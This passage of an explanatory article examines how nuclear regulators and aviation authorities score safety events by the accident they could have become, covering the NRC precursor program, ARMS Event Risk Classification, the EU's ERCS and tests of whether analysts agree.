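| Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco | 0.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| The other 39 significant precursors | 0.3 | 0.7 × 10⁻³ |

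Three events therefore account for about 85% of the estimate. Some of the smaller scores have also changed since 1982. The current list has 41 events from those years, or 42 with Three Mile Island, so at least ten of the original 52 are no longer on it.

### The industry's reply

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, assembled its own team and replied within three months. It concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high, which would make it about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. Minogue (1983), the NRC's director of research, explained the dispute to his colleagues there in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*.

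Some of the institute's objections concerned the scores themselves. It argued that the event trees were too general to represent the equipment at particular plants, that some of the precursors did not belong in the study, and that the analysts had given operators too little credit for improvising. These objections are serious, because a judgement about whether a crew would get a failed diesel generator working again can change a score tenfold.

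But objections to the smaller scores cannot explain a thirtyfold cut. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the industry also gave Three Mile Island a probability of 100%. One accident counted in full gives a rate as low as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year only if it is averaged over nearly 7,000 reactor-years, and American reactors had run for several hundred. Most of the cut must have come from the institute's assumption that repairs and new procedures since the accident had made a repeat much less likely.

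That assumption is reasonable for predicting the 1980s, but it doesn't show that the estimate for the 1970s was wrong. The institute also counted reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors from after 1979, which lowers the rate whether or not reactors had become safer.

After considering the reviews, the contractors lowered their range by about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 × 10⁻³. Minogue compared this range with the average from individual plants' published risk studies, about 3 × 10⁻⁴. He thought the two were compatible if the precursor data excluded the three largest events, assuming the industry had fixed their causes. The rough breakdown above supports his view, because the remaining events give 7 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the plants' figure.

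A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, an apparent fall by a factor of between five and fourteen, but the earlier period included an accident and the later one did not. Without the three largest events, the fall is only about threefold. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's follow-up study of those two years, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, could not establish that every decrease in failure rates was statistically significant, although the evidence as a whole pointed to a lower risk.

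Minogue regarded the core damage frequency as the program's least reliable result, as well as its most famous. An event report records the start of an accident sequence, so the further an analyst follows the event tree towards core damage, the more the estimate depends on extrapolation. Even the failure rate for emergency feedwater, a step well before core damage, was based on eight events.

He had more confidence in the program's ability to identify important events. He wrote that critics had fairly questioned the exact scores, but that the top 52 events were still a defensible selection from 19,400 reports. The program could also reveal accident sequences that risk models had missed. Rancho Seco was arguably an example, because the reactor cooled so quickly that engineers began to study whether such a shock could crack a pressurised reactor vessel.

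Even when used only to rank events, the scores could mislead. In June 1980 a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down when it should have. The event scored only about 3 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because the shutdown system had worked not long before, so the fault could not have existed for long. Minogue still considered it an important warning about the reliability of such systems.

### Counting the same danger twice

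The plain sum of scores is also too high, as Johnson and Rasmuson showed, because it counts some of the danger twice. On the invented railway, this raised the average score from 0.2 to 0.36. In general, if only one barrier stands between an event and core damage, and it fails with probability p, the average score is p(2 − p), which is almost twice the true probability when the barrier is reliable.

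The error grows with the number of barriers. If every event tests all of them, and they fail independently, the average score is too high by a factor of

(2 − p₁)(2 − p₂) … (2 − pₙ)

The invented plant with two diesel generators had four barriers against a loss of outside power, with failure probabilities of 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.2. A loss of outside power there leads to core damage 9 times in a million, but the average score would be about 120 in a million, which is too high by a factor of 1.97 × 1.97 × 1.95 × 1.8, or about 13.6. If the plant needs each barrier only after the previous one has failed, the average score is too high by a factor of about 4.7.

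This doesn't make any individual score wrong. A loss of power is more dangerous when one diesel generator has also failed. The error appears only when someone adds the scores and treats the total as an accident rate.

One way to avoid double counting is to score every loss of outside power at 9 × 10⁻⁶, whatever else failed that day. But the estimate then depends entirely on the failure rates already in the model, and nobody learns anything from the failures.

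A Bayesian method uses the failures to update those rates instead. Suppose the diesel failure rate of 0.03 carries as much weight as 3 failures in 100 starts, and the plant's diesels then fail 4 times in 50 starts. The updated rate is 7 failures in 150 starts, or 0.047. With this rate in the event tree, the conditional probability of core damage rises from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each failure counts once, as evidence about diesels, and so does each successful start. The method still relies on the event tree, so it cannot correct for a missing path or for failures that share a cause the model ignores.

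### Have the scores forecast any accidents?

The scores for 1969 to 1979 closely match the accident record, but this is probably a coincidence. Without Three Mile Island, the scores of the significant precursors add up to 1.00, and there was one accident. A single accident would be unsurprising if the true expected number were anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. The plain sum also overstates the risk, and two events account for 70% of this one.

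The years since then are more informative. No American commercial reactor has suffered core damage since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. Even the lower end of the revised estimate for the 1970s would imply about six accidents over that period, and a 0.3% chance of none. So either that estimate was too high or reactors became much safer.

The accident record cannot show much beyond that. The chance of no accidents would be about a third if the rate had stayed at the 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ estimated for 1980 and 1981, and between a half and three-quarters if the industry's figure was right. Recent scores are too low to check against the record. Dividing the highest possible total for 2015 to 2024 by the decade's reactor-years gives about 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year for each reactor, or less than one accident every 3,000 years for the whole country. Wheatley and colleagues used actual accidents to estimate a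 worldwide rate a hundred times higher. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because precursor scores leave out events below the threshold and any path to core damage that the models lack.

A harder test of a scoring system is whether it would have drawn attention to an accident in advance. The obvious case is the event at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977. A false signal closed a feedwater valve, and the water ran low in one of the steam generators. A relief valve then opened nine times rapidly before it stuck. The accident at Three Mile Island also involved a loss of feedwater.

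Nobody calculated the event's score of 10⁻³ until after the accident, when it was too late to help. Work on the scores started on 15 June 1979, eleven weeks after the accident, and Minarick and Kukielka completed their report in April 1982. By then the industry knew what a stuck-open relief valve could lead to, and that hindsight may have influenced the score.

Even if the score had existed in early 1979, it would not have stood out. The NRC list has 36 significant precursors from before the accident, and 29 of them scored higher than this one. One of those 29 was at Three Mile Island 2 itself. In April 1978, relief valves in the steam system stuck open for about four minutes after the reactor tripped, and the reactor quickly cooled and lost pressure. The event scored 6 × 10⁻³, but 25 other reactors had at least one entry on the list by then.

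A working program might still have helped, more through its analyses than its rankings. The list has only eight events from 1977, so engineers could have studied each one closely. A detailed account of the Davis-Besse event, sent to every plant with similar equipment, could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island regardless of whether the event scored 10⁻³ or 10⁻².

The list gives a stronger hint about which plants will have more precursors. Davis-Besse appears on it seven times, more than any other reactor, with three entries from late 1977 and the last from 2002. But this is weak evidence, because it is a single case and nobody chose Davis-Besse in advance. Minarick and Kukielka looked for patterns among their 52 significant events and found no clear differences by reactor type, manufacturer, power or age.

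For many years the scores also arrived too late to warn anyone. In February 1983 the reactor at Salem 1 in New Jersey twice failed to shut down automatically, three days apart, an event that now scores 5 × 10⁻³. The program had skipped 1982 and 1983. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* reports that analysts returned to those years only after they had covered 1984 to 1994, and that they found 109 precursors at 51 reactors. The NRC now publishes its results within months of each year's end, so its recent scores could at least serve as forecasts.

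Properly testing whether the scores predict accidents would require more accidents than the United States has had. Researchers at ETH Zurich, including Wheatley and Kröger, have built a worldwide database of about 1,250 nuclear events, which includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even with those accidents, there are only five damaged cores to study. An analyst would also have to score the earlier events at those plants using only what people knew before the accidents.

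## How do airlines score an event by the accident it could have become?

An airline can't run a reactor-style analysis on every report it receives, because some reports call for urgent action. The Event Risk Classification (ERC) gives an analyst two questions and a small grid of numbers instead. It comes from the ARMS working group, a team of safety specialists from airlines and other organisations that started work in June 2007. (ARMS first stood for Airline Risk Management Solutions, and later for Aviation Risk Management Solutions.)

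The group began by asking what risk is left to assess after an aircraft has landed safely. Risk involves uncertainty, but the outcome of a past event is already known.

In *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology*, Nisula (2010) gives the group's answer as event-based risk, which is the risk, at the moment an event took place, that it would escalate into an accident. The NRC's conditional core damage probability measures much the same thing for a reactor, but it is calculated, while the ERC relies on an analyst's judgement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, also treats the outcome as a poor guide to the danger. ICAO (2022) cites a note in its rules that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result.

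### What ordinary risk grids leave open

Before ARMS, analysts usually scored events on a grid of severity against likelihood. The ARMS group complained that it was unclear what the severity and likelihood refer to, so analysts answer different questions and get inconsistent results.

Nisula (2008), in *Operational Risk Management*, illustrates the problem with an invented event. A maintenance error weakens the brakes of an aircraft carrying 110 passengers. The aircraft almost runs off the end of the runway, but the only damage is a few blown tyres. An analyst could base the severity score on the blown tyres, on an overrun with some injuries and perhaps a few deaths, or on a crash that kills everyone. The likelihood score could be based on the same maintenance error, a near-overrun or an actual overrun, at this airport or any other. Two analysts who agree on all the facts could therefore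 give the event very different scores.

Another problem is that adding up one score per event counts frequency twice, because a likelihood score already reflects how often such events happen. Suppose an airline multiplies severity by the number of similar events that year. Ten events with a severity of 5 score 50 each, or 500 in total. If the number of events doubles to twenty the next year, each scores 100 and the total quadruples to 2,000.

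The ERC avoids this by leaving frequency out of each event's score. Counting the events already accounts for frequency, as in the sum for the invented railway, so each event's weight should reflect only how close it came to an accident and how bad that accident would have been.

### The two questions

Analysts first ask what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had become an accident. Nisula warns that they often stop at an intermediate stage. If mechanics leave tools inside an aircraft, for instance, the assessment should continue beyond the unairworthy aircraft leaving the hangar to the accidents that could follow, such as damaged computers and a loss of control in flight.

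The analyst shouldn't rule out an accident at this stage for being improbable, because the second question covers probability. But if several accidents were possible, the analyst picks the most credible one, which may not be the worst. In Nisula's example of a landing in a rainstorm, the candidates include a slow overrun with many injuries and a fast one that kills nearly everyone.

The second question is how effective the remaining barriers were. The analyst ignores any barrier that had already failed and considers both the number and the strength of the others, in the circumstances of that day. Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a presentation for ICAO's Middle East office, describes the four possible answers:

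- **Effective:** there was a good safety margin, typically made up of several good barriers.
- **Limited:** the situation was abnormal and harder to manage, but a considerable margin remained.
- **Minimal:** some barriers were still in place, but together they offered little protection.
- **Not effective:** the accident happened, or only luck or exceptional skill prevented it.

The two answers pick out a box in the grid. These are the values that Nisula presented in 2008:

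| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor: minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Negligible: no injury or damage possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row counts as a single box, so there are thirteen boxes. In the final version, every box has its own value, so the 20 in the major row, for example, became 21.

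The box's colour determines what the airline does next. The airline investigates a red event immediately, and either investigates a yellow event or assesses its risk more fully. It records a green event in the database, where it can still contribute to a trend. Airlines can change the values and the colour bands.

### Where the numbers come from

Nisula reports that the group based the values on data about accident losses, and that several members tested the grid as it evolved. The numbers follow a simple pattern. Above the bottom row, each score is the product of a severity factor and a barrier factor:

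- Severity: minor 1, major 5, catastrophic 25
- Barriers: effective 2, limited 4, minimal 20, not effective 100

Moving up one grade of severity always multiplies the score by five. Weakening the barriers by one grade doubles the score, and each further grade multiplies it by five.

Loss data can support the severity factors, since they show how much more a catastrophic accident costs than a major one. The barrier factors seem to rest more on judgement, because the cost of an accident doesn't show how often a "limited" set of barriers would have failed to prevent it.

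The top grade is also very broad. An accident that kills three people gets the same severity factor as one that kills three hundred.

### Scoring a fuel spill, a cigarette and a near-overrun

In an example from an ICAO training course, an Airbus A310 was ready to leave its stand when someone noticed a pool of fuel 25 metres long and 5 metres wide. On an ordinary grid, the course rated the likelihood "remote" and the severity "hazardous". The resulting score, 3B, meant the risk was acceptable with precautions but might need a decision by management. Nisula asks whether the 3B applies to this airport, this type of aircraft or fuel spills in general.

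For the ERC, Nisula takes a fire under the aircraft as the most credible accident and grades it major. The remaining barriers he lists include the scarcity of ignition sources, the cabin's ability to keep a fire out for a while, and the exits passengers could still have used. He also counts the chance that the aircraft would have moved away before a fire started, although that looks more like luck than a barrier. He judges the barriers limited, which gives a score of 21 and a yellow rating.

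With the rounder 2008 values, the score is 20, and we can see how much each judgement matters:

| Change in judgement | New score |
|---|---|
| The fire could have killed three or more people | 100 |
| The fire would have caused only minor injuries | 4 |
| The remaining barriers were minimal | 100 |
| The remaining barriers were effective | 10 |
| No injury or damage was possible | 1 |

A one-grade change in severity affects an event's score at least as much as a one-grade change in the barriers. Across the three severity grades above negligible, though, the barriers have the larger total effect, changing a score by up to a factor of 50, compared with 25 for severity.

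Nisula also describes a cigarette end that the crew finds in an aircraft lavatory. No fire started, but one could have, with deadly fumes. The smoking ban had failed, but the smoke detector, the fire-resistant bin, the extinguisher and the non-toxic cabin materials all remained. If an analyst chooses the deadly fire as the most credible accident and rates these barriers effective, the event scores 50. That is more than twice the score of the fuel spill, even though stronger barriers remained. If the passenger had also covered the smoke detector, and the analyst therefore rated the barriers minimal, the score would be 500.

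Two reasonable analysts could score the near-overrun very differently. One might expect an overrun to kill one or two people at most and rate the remaining barriers as minimal, for a score of 100. The other might expect at least three deaths and conclude that the aircraft stopped in time only by luck, for a score of 2,500. The second score is 25 times the first, although the analysts' answers differ by only one grade on each question.

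The ERC reduces the original problem because both analysts now answer the same questions, and a colleague can see exactly where they disagree. Nisula accepts that deciding whether an accident was possible and judging the barriers both remain partly subjective. *Fuzzy Risk Assessment of Aviation Events* (Sharov and Vurobyov, 2017) applies fuzzy logic to the ARMS grid, so an event near the boundary between two categories can belong partly to each.

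### Adding up an airline's risk

An airline can add up its scores by airport, phase of flight or month. Nisula charts the number, rate and total ERC score of unstable approaches at each of five airports. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft nears the runway too fast or too high. An airport with few unstable approaches can still have a high total score if some of them came close to a serious accident.

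According to Chakib, the sum of the scores represents the risk that the airline took over the period. One bad event can dominate the sum, as in these two months at an invented airline:

| Score per event | Events in January | Points in January | Events in February | Points in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 120 | 240 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 32 | 320 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7 | 140 |
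| 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Total | 500 | 1,200 | 400 | 3,440 |

From January to February, the number of reports falls by a fifth, but the total score nearly triples. A single event accounts for 73% of February's points, as many as 250 events scoring 10 would add. A weighted total should work this way, but the trend then depends on one judgement. If the analyst had rated that event's barriers "minimal", it would have scored 500, and February's total would have been 1,440, 20% above January's.

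A quarter of January's points come from events that could not have hurt anyone, because even a negligible event scores 1. If an airline persuades its staff to report more of these events, its total will rise even though its flights are no more dangerous.

The ERC also understates the difference between a mild event and a close call. On the invented railway, the train that stopped in the path of an express was 20,000 times as likely to end in a collision as one that stopped within the spare track. If we score both with the ERC as potential catastrophes, the close call gets 2,500 points and the mild overrun gets 50, so the close call counts only 50 times as much. The quiet year's twenty overruns then come to 1,000 points and the bad year's come to 3,450. The bad year scores only about three and a half times as high, though it was a thousand times as dangerous.

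An airline's mildest events may be less safe than those overruns, so the distortion could be smaller in practice. But when several good barriers make an accident extremely unlikely, the ERC gives the event too much weight compared with a close call. This does little harm when an analyst is choosing which report to investigate first. It matters more when a manager takes a rising total to mean that a crash is becoming more likely, because many mild events can also raise the total.

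### Recurring problems

The ARMS group designed a companion method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment (SIRA), for problems that recur, such as poor de-icing on one type of aircraft. The ERC estimates how dangerous a past event was after some barriers had failed, while SIRA estimates the risk of future accidents and starts with every barrier in place. The analyst estimates how often a triggering event occurs, how often a first set of barriers fails to prevent a dangerous situation, how often a second set fails to stop it from becoming an accident, and how severe the accident would be. In one of Nisula's examples, the trigger occurs once in 100,000 flights and each set of barriers fails one time in ten, which gives one accident in 10 million flights. This is SIRA's limit for accidents of major severity.

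### ICAO's verdict, and uses outside aviation

ICAO's Safety Management Panel assessed the ERC in January 2024. Its assessment, *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), calls the method simple and practical, and far less subjective than a typical risk grid when people with the right expertise use it. The assessment doesn't cite any test in which different analysts scored the same events, so this is the panel's opinion of the design.

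One limitation the panel lists is that an organisation needs a model of the barriers in its own field before it can use the ERC. An airline's list won't suit a maintenance company or an air traffic control centre, which may be several steps removed from the accident.

Another limitation is that the ERC assumes a linear model of accidents, in which an event leads towards disaster as one barrier after another fails. The panel notes that this conflicts with systems thinking, which looks at how the parts of a system affect one another. Sometimes every part works as intended but the combination is dangerous, and an analyst looking for failed barriers may find none. Nisula's doctoral thesis, *A Risk Management Framework for a Complex Adaptive Transport System* (2018), later addressed how to manage risk in these more complex systems.

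Nobody maintains the method any more. The working group has disbanded, and ICAO found that no one had reviewed the process since 2010. Companies still promote it. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026), for example, tells aircraft operators that it works for ground handling and engineering as well as flying.

ICAO states that the ERC's designers did not intend it for any industry other than aviation. But the ARMS group wrote that, although it had developed the method mainly for flight safety, the concepts could apply to "other types of risk". Both can be right, because the ERC's two questions make sense for almost any hazardous activity, while its severity grades, list of barriers and weights all come from aviation.

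For Finland's transport agency, Nisula (2015) adapted both SIRA and a method for scoring single events to cover all modes of transport. The event-scoring method needed new severity scales. It assigns separate severity points for harm to people, harm to the environment and damage to property, multiplies each by the probability the analyst has chosen, and adds the results. Property damage scores 114 points per million euros, up to 20,000 points, so an accident that would have destroyed €2 million of property gets 228 points before the analyst applies the probability.

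## How does the European Risk Classification Scheme turn barriers into a number?

Airlines can change the ERC's values and colour bands, so a regulator can't safely add one airline's scores to another's. The EU has a common method for that purpose, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), which uses the same weights for every event. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the rules, which national aviation authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have had to use to score events since 1 January 2023.

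The scheme is optional for airlines, airports and other companies. They must give a risk score to every event they report, but they can choose the method. In France, according to DSAC's *Guide classification du risque des comptes-rendus d'événements de sécurité* (2022), a company has 72 hours from learning of an event to send in a first score, which it then revises as its investigation continues. (DSAC is the French civil aviation safety directorate.)

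An ERCS score depends on the worst likely accident an event could have become and how close the event came to it, not on the actual outcome. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) explains why with two events. Official statistics class a near miss between two aircraft in the air as a serious incident, even though it was more dangerous than the second event, in which a ground vehicle hit an aircraft. The statistics class that collision as an accident because it caused substantial damage.

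### Grading the possible accident

The analyst first picks the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, called key risk areas. They include collisions in the air or on a runway, excursions (leaving the runway), fires and "aircraft upset", in which the aircraft strays from its normal flying state and could hit the ground out of control. The analyst then works out how many people such an accident could have killed, and the two answers together determine a letter.

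| Letter | Worst likely accident | Value if the accident happens |
|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 possible deaths | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 possible deaths | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 possible deaths, or a destroyed aircraft | 100,000 |
| I | One possible death, a life-changing injury or substantial damage | 10,000 |
| E | Lesser injuries or minor damage | 1,000 |
| A | No likelihood of an accident | 0 |

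The size of the aircraft usually determines the letter. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* puts an event in the top category if it involves a large aircraft with room for more than 100 passengers. The category also covers events involving a cargo aircraft of the same size, even with only a few crew on board, or any aircraft in a heavily populated area.

These criteria leave less room for judgement than the ERC does. Two ERC analysts could disagree about how many of the 110 passengers would have died in Nisula's near-overrun. Under the ERCS, both would start from the size of the aircraft, and both would probably choose S because it is the highest grade for an excursion, however many seats the aircraft has.

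The ERCS analyst begins with the most likely type of accident and then assumes that it turns out badly. DSAC therefore simplifies slightly when it says the methods differ in pessimism, with the analyst considering the most credible accident under the ERC and the worst under the ERCS.

### Eight barriers in a fixed order

The second half of the score measures how close the event came to an accident. The regulation lists eight barriers, roughly in the order they could stop an accident, and gives each a weight.

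| | Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2 | Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3 | Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4 | People noticing the danger and acting on it | 2 |
| 5 | Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 |
| 6 | Late recovery | 1 |
| 7 | Protections that limit the harm, including "providence" | 1 |
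| 8 | Low energy (only for excursions, ground damage and injuries) | 1 |

The analyst identifies the stopping barrier, which is the one that kept the event from becoming an accident. This barrier counts in full toward the sum, as does each barrier below it in the table that the analyst knows or assumes was still in place. Barriers above it add nothing because they didn't prevent the accident. Barriers that had failed or were irrelevant to the event also add nothing.

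The weights add up to a number between 0 and 18. Halving the sum and rounding up gives a barrier score from 0 to 9, where 0 means that the accident happened. If V is the value in the severity table and b is the barrier score, then

value of the event = V × 10⁻ᵇ

An event with the letter X and a barrier score of 3 is written X3 and has a value of 1,000.

The regulation also suggests three colours to show how urgently an authority should act. It defines each colour by a list of scores, and each list covers a separate range of numerical values. Red scores have values of 5,000 or more, yellow scores 50 to 1,000, and green scores 10 or less.

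### A near-collision on a runway

Suppose an airliner with 150 people on board is about to land when another aircraft taxis onto the runway. The possible accident is a runway collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The analyst then decides which barrier stopped it. In each row of this table, the analyst judges that all the later barriers were still in place.

| What stopped the collision | Weights | Sum | Score | Value | Colour |
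|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late recovery: the pilots see the other aircraft at the last moment and pull up | 1 + 1 | 2 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Warning system: an alarm sounds in the control tower, and the controller tells the pilots to climb away | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 | X3 | 1,000 | Yellow |
| Awareness: the pilots hear on the radio that the other aircraft is entering the runway, and abandon the landing | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 7 | X4 | 100 | Yellow |

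The last 1 in each row stands for protections. The low-energy barrier doesn't apply to runway collisions.

The first case counts a thousand times as much as the last, although nobody is hurt in any of the three. When the pilots notice the danger early, an alarm and a last-second climb could still have saved them if they had missed it, but when they notice it at the last moment, almost no other protection is left.

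The score also depends on barriers that nobody tested. If the airport in the last row has no warning system, the sum falls from 7 to 4, and the event becomes an X2 with a value of 10,000. The result is the same if the airport has one but the analyst can't find out whether it was working and assumes it wasn't. Assuming it was working gives 100 instead. The analyst labels either judgement as an assumption, but it counts the same as a known fact in the calculation.

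Rounding also means that lowering the sum by one doesn't always change the value. If the analyst in the second row decides that no protections remained, the sum drops from 5 to 4 and the value rises tenfold. The same decision by the analyst in the first row lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but leaves the value unchanged.

The scheme also gives credit for luck. If the two aircraft miss each other purely by chance, "providence" has a weight of 1, so the event scores X1, the same as for a last-second climb. On the ERC, by contrast, an event that only luck kept from disaster gets the same score as the disaster itself.

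Of EASA's two examples, the near miss in the air scores X1, worth 100,000, if it involved large airliners and a last-second manoeuvre. The vehicle collision caused substantial damage, which puts it in row I, and no barriers were left because it actually happened. It scores I0, worth 10,000.

### A probability in name only

The regulation calls the barrier half of the score "probability", but it isn't an estimate in the way the NRC's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is. An NRC analyst starts from recorded failure rates and can adjust them for the plant.

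The ERCS weights are the same for every airport and aircraft, and the regulation cites no data to support them. Every two points of weight make an event ten times less serious, so before rounding, a working alarm divides the value by about 32, and sound design and maintenance divide it by about 316. Each barrier counts in full or not at all. Fog might make it harder both to notice another aircraft and to avoid it at the last moment, but an analyst can't give late recovery half its usual weight.

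It is tempting to read the values as probabilities all the same. If an accident that happened is worth 1,000,000, then an X3 event, worth 1,000, ought to have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one. The European records let us test this reading. For 2023 and 2024, EASA counts 4,790 records that scored X3, 12,952 that scored X4 and 38,606 that scored X5. At face value, their expected number of accidents is

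4,790/1,000 + 12,952/10,000 + 38,606/100,000 ≈ 6.5

The true sum would be higher, because this one leaves out every X1 and X2, and more than half of all records had no usable score. Yet European airlines had at most one accident of this size in those two years, the 2024 crash of a cargo aircraft into a house near an airport. If the expected number had been 6.5, the chance of one or none would be about 1%. Some events may have been recorded twice, but the most likely explanation is that these events were much safer than the literal reading implies.

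This doesn't affect the ranking if every value is too high by the same factor, but it can if the steps are the wrong size. Suppose one type of event produces a single X1 in a year and another produces 500 X4s. With tenfold steps, the X1 is worth 100,000 and the X4s total 50,000, so the first type looks twice as dangerous. With fivefold steps, the X1 would be worth 200,000 and the X4s would total 800,000, so the second type would look four times as dangerous. The regulation doesn't show that ten is a better choice than five.

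The severity values are also a convention. An accident that could kill one person counts a hundredth as much as one that could kill more than 100, roughly in proportion to the lives at risk. The match is poorer between these extremes. An accident that could kill two people counts ten times as much as one that could kill one, but the same as one that could kill nineteen. The value stops rising above 100 deaths, so an aircraft with 500 seats counts the same as one with 110.

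Still, the scale has an advantage over the ERC, where many mild events can together outweigh a close call. The most common score in the European data is X9, with 54,851 records that total about 55 points, roughly half the score of one X4. If analysts had used the ERC and rated all these records as potential catastrophes with effective barriers, each would have scored 50, and their total would have equalled that of about 1,100 fatal crashes. Events that could not have led to an accident score 0 on the European scale and 1 on the ERC, so they add nothing to the European total.

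### Converting other people's scores

Most airlines and air traffic control organisations already had their own methods for classifying risk when the ERCS became compulsory for authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) therefore sets out how to translate two of these methods, the ERC and the Risk Analysis Tool (RAT), into the ERCS. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, developed the RAT for events such as two aircraft flying too close together.

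When an authority converts an ERC score directly, it translates the analyst's answer about the remaining barriers into an ERCS barrier score but discards the answer about severity. It takes the severity letter from the type of event and the aircraft's weight class instead. This avoids a clash between the ERC's "most credible" accident and the ERCS's "worst likely" one. If the report omits the type of event or the weight class, the authority has to work out the letter from scratch. Direct conversion works only for the standard grid with four grades on each side, so scores from an airline that has redesigned its grid need manual conversion.

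The RAT confusingly uses "severity" to mean mainly how close an event came to catastrophe. According to DSAC, it combines how far apart the aircraft were, how fast they were approaching each other, and how well the controllers and pilots kept control of the situation. It doesn't account for how many people might have died. An authority therefore converts the RAT's overall severity grade into the ERCS barrier score, and again gets the letter from the aircraft.

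That works only if the report has an overall grade, which combines the performance of air traffic control with that of the aircraft. If the report has only the air traffic control grade, the authority must assess the ERCS barriers one by one, using that grade as a partial guide. No conversion exists for events that the RAT classes as specific to air traffic management.

Converting an ERC or RAT grade gives a coarser barrier score than assessing each barrier. The ERC and the convertible RAT grades each have four levels of closeness, so a direct conversion can produce at most four of the ten ERCS barrier scores. Assessing each barrier takes longer but can separate cases that fall in the same ERC box. DSAC warns that the eight barriers are so general that an analyst first has to examine an organisation's own barriers in detail, and the ERCS doesn't include instructions for doing this.

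Whichever method a company uses, the national authority or EASA must review the classification, correct it if necessary and endorse an ERCS score. The report then goes into the European Central Repository, a shared database of aviation events. By 31 March 2026, EU countries had to send the European Commission and EASA their first reports on how they use the scheme, and they must report again every five years.

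### What EASA does with the totals

EASA adds up the numerical values for each key risk area to see where the danger is concentrated, and uses the results when planning safety work across Europe. It began doing this before the rules were final. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018), a Flight Safety Foundation article, reports the first results, for 2013 to 2017. Runway excursions and aircraft upsets had the highest totals for airlines and business jets. At that stage EASA scored only accidents and serious incidents. It put 103 of the 114 airline events from 2017 (90%) in the higher-risk half of the scale, so the scale did little to separate them.

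The 2025 review also includes ordinary incidents, which are far more numerous, and uses scores that national authorities gave in 2023 and 2024. Excursions are no longer in the top three for airlines and business jets. Because the method changed, the new ranking can't show whether excursions have become less dangerous.

The table compares the new ranking with a plain count of accidents and serious incidents.

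| Rank | By total score, airlines and business jets | By number of accidents and serious incidents, all aviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aircraft upset | Aircraft upset (422) |
| 2 | Collision in the air | Excursion (206) |
| 3 | Collision on a runway | Collision in the air (185) |

Runway collisions aren't in the top five by number. Flying into the ground under control comes fourth, with 151, and miscellaneous injuries fifth, with 110. Part of the difference comes from the mix of aircraft, since the right-hand column includes light aircraft and gliders. But the pattern is similar for airlines alone. When EASA sorts their accidents and serious incidents from 2020 to 2024 by what happened, runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on the runway by mistake) come ninth of fourteen categories, behind equipment failures and ground handling. These incursions are fairly rare, but they can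 put two full airliners in each other's path.

If the count includes every scored record in European aviation, down to the mildest, miscellaneous injuries come second, with about 29,500 records, slightly ahead of possible mid-air collisions, with about 28,800. For airlines and business jets, possible mid-air collisions outrank those injuries by total score, as they should, because a collision can kill far more people than a fall on the aircraft steps.

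EASA's ranking is still provisional. Of more than 141,000 events involving airlines and business jets, only about 65,000, or 46%, had both a score and a key risk area. Across all of aviation the figure was 28%. More than 87,000 records had "pending" instead of a score, a practice that appears to be limited to one country. If authorities tend to score some kinds of event first, the ranking partly reflects that order.

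Aircraft upset moved to the top of the list only in the 2025 edition. EASA attributes the changes in ranking since the previous year to how completely authorities filled in the scores and to the types of event people reported. It also cautions that the totals describe the risks of the period and do not predict future ones.

A few dozen borderline scoring decisions could also change the order. Just 48 events scored X1 would match the combined value of all 4,790 scored X3, and whether an event scores X1 or X3 can depend on whether the analyst credits the pilots or the alarm.

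## How far can the scores be trusted?

Borderline scoring decisions would hardly matter if trained analysts nearly always judged alike, but the few published tests suggest that they don't.

### Do analysts agree?

For *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) worked with a large European airline and asked ten accident investigators to judge the worst possible outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of twelve real events. Agreement among the investigators was low to moderate.

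The ERC's first question asks for the most credible outcome, so this result counts directly against it, although ten people is a small sample. The result matters less for the ERCS, because the size of the aircraft usually determines the severity letter. Both schemes depend most on judging how good the remaining barriers were. The study didn't cover that judgement, and there seems to be no published test of it.

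Badanik, Janossy and Dijkstra asked airline pilots for actual probabilities in *The Use of Expert Judgement Methods for Deriving Accident Probabilities in Aviation*. The pilots gave low, middle and high estimates of how many accidents of each type would follow from 10,000 occurrences of a given event in the flight data. To decide whose estimates to use, the researchers also asked eight questions with known answers, such as how many airline flights took place worldwide in 2010. They later dropped one question because some pilots had received a different version, and software weighted the pilots by their answers to the rest. One of the five Boeing 777 pilots received all the weight, so the other four had no influence on the result.

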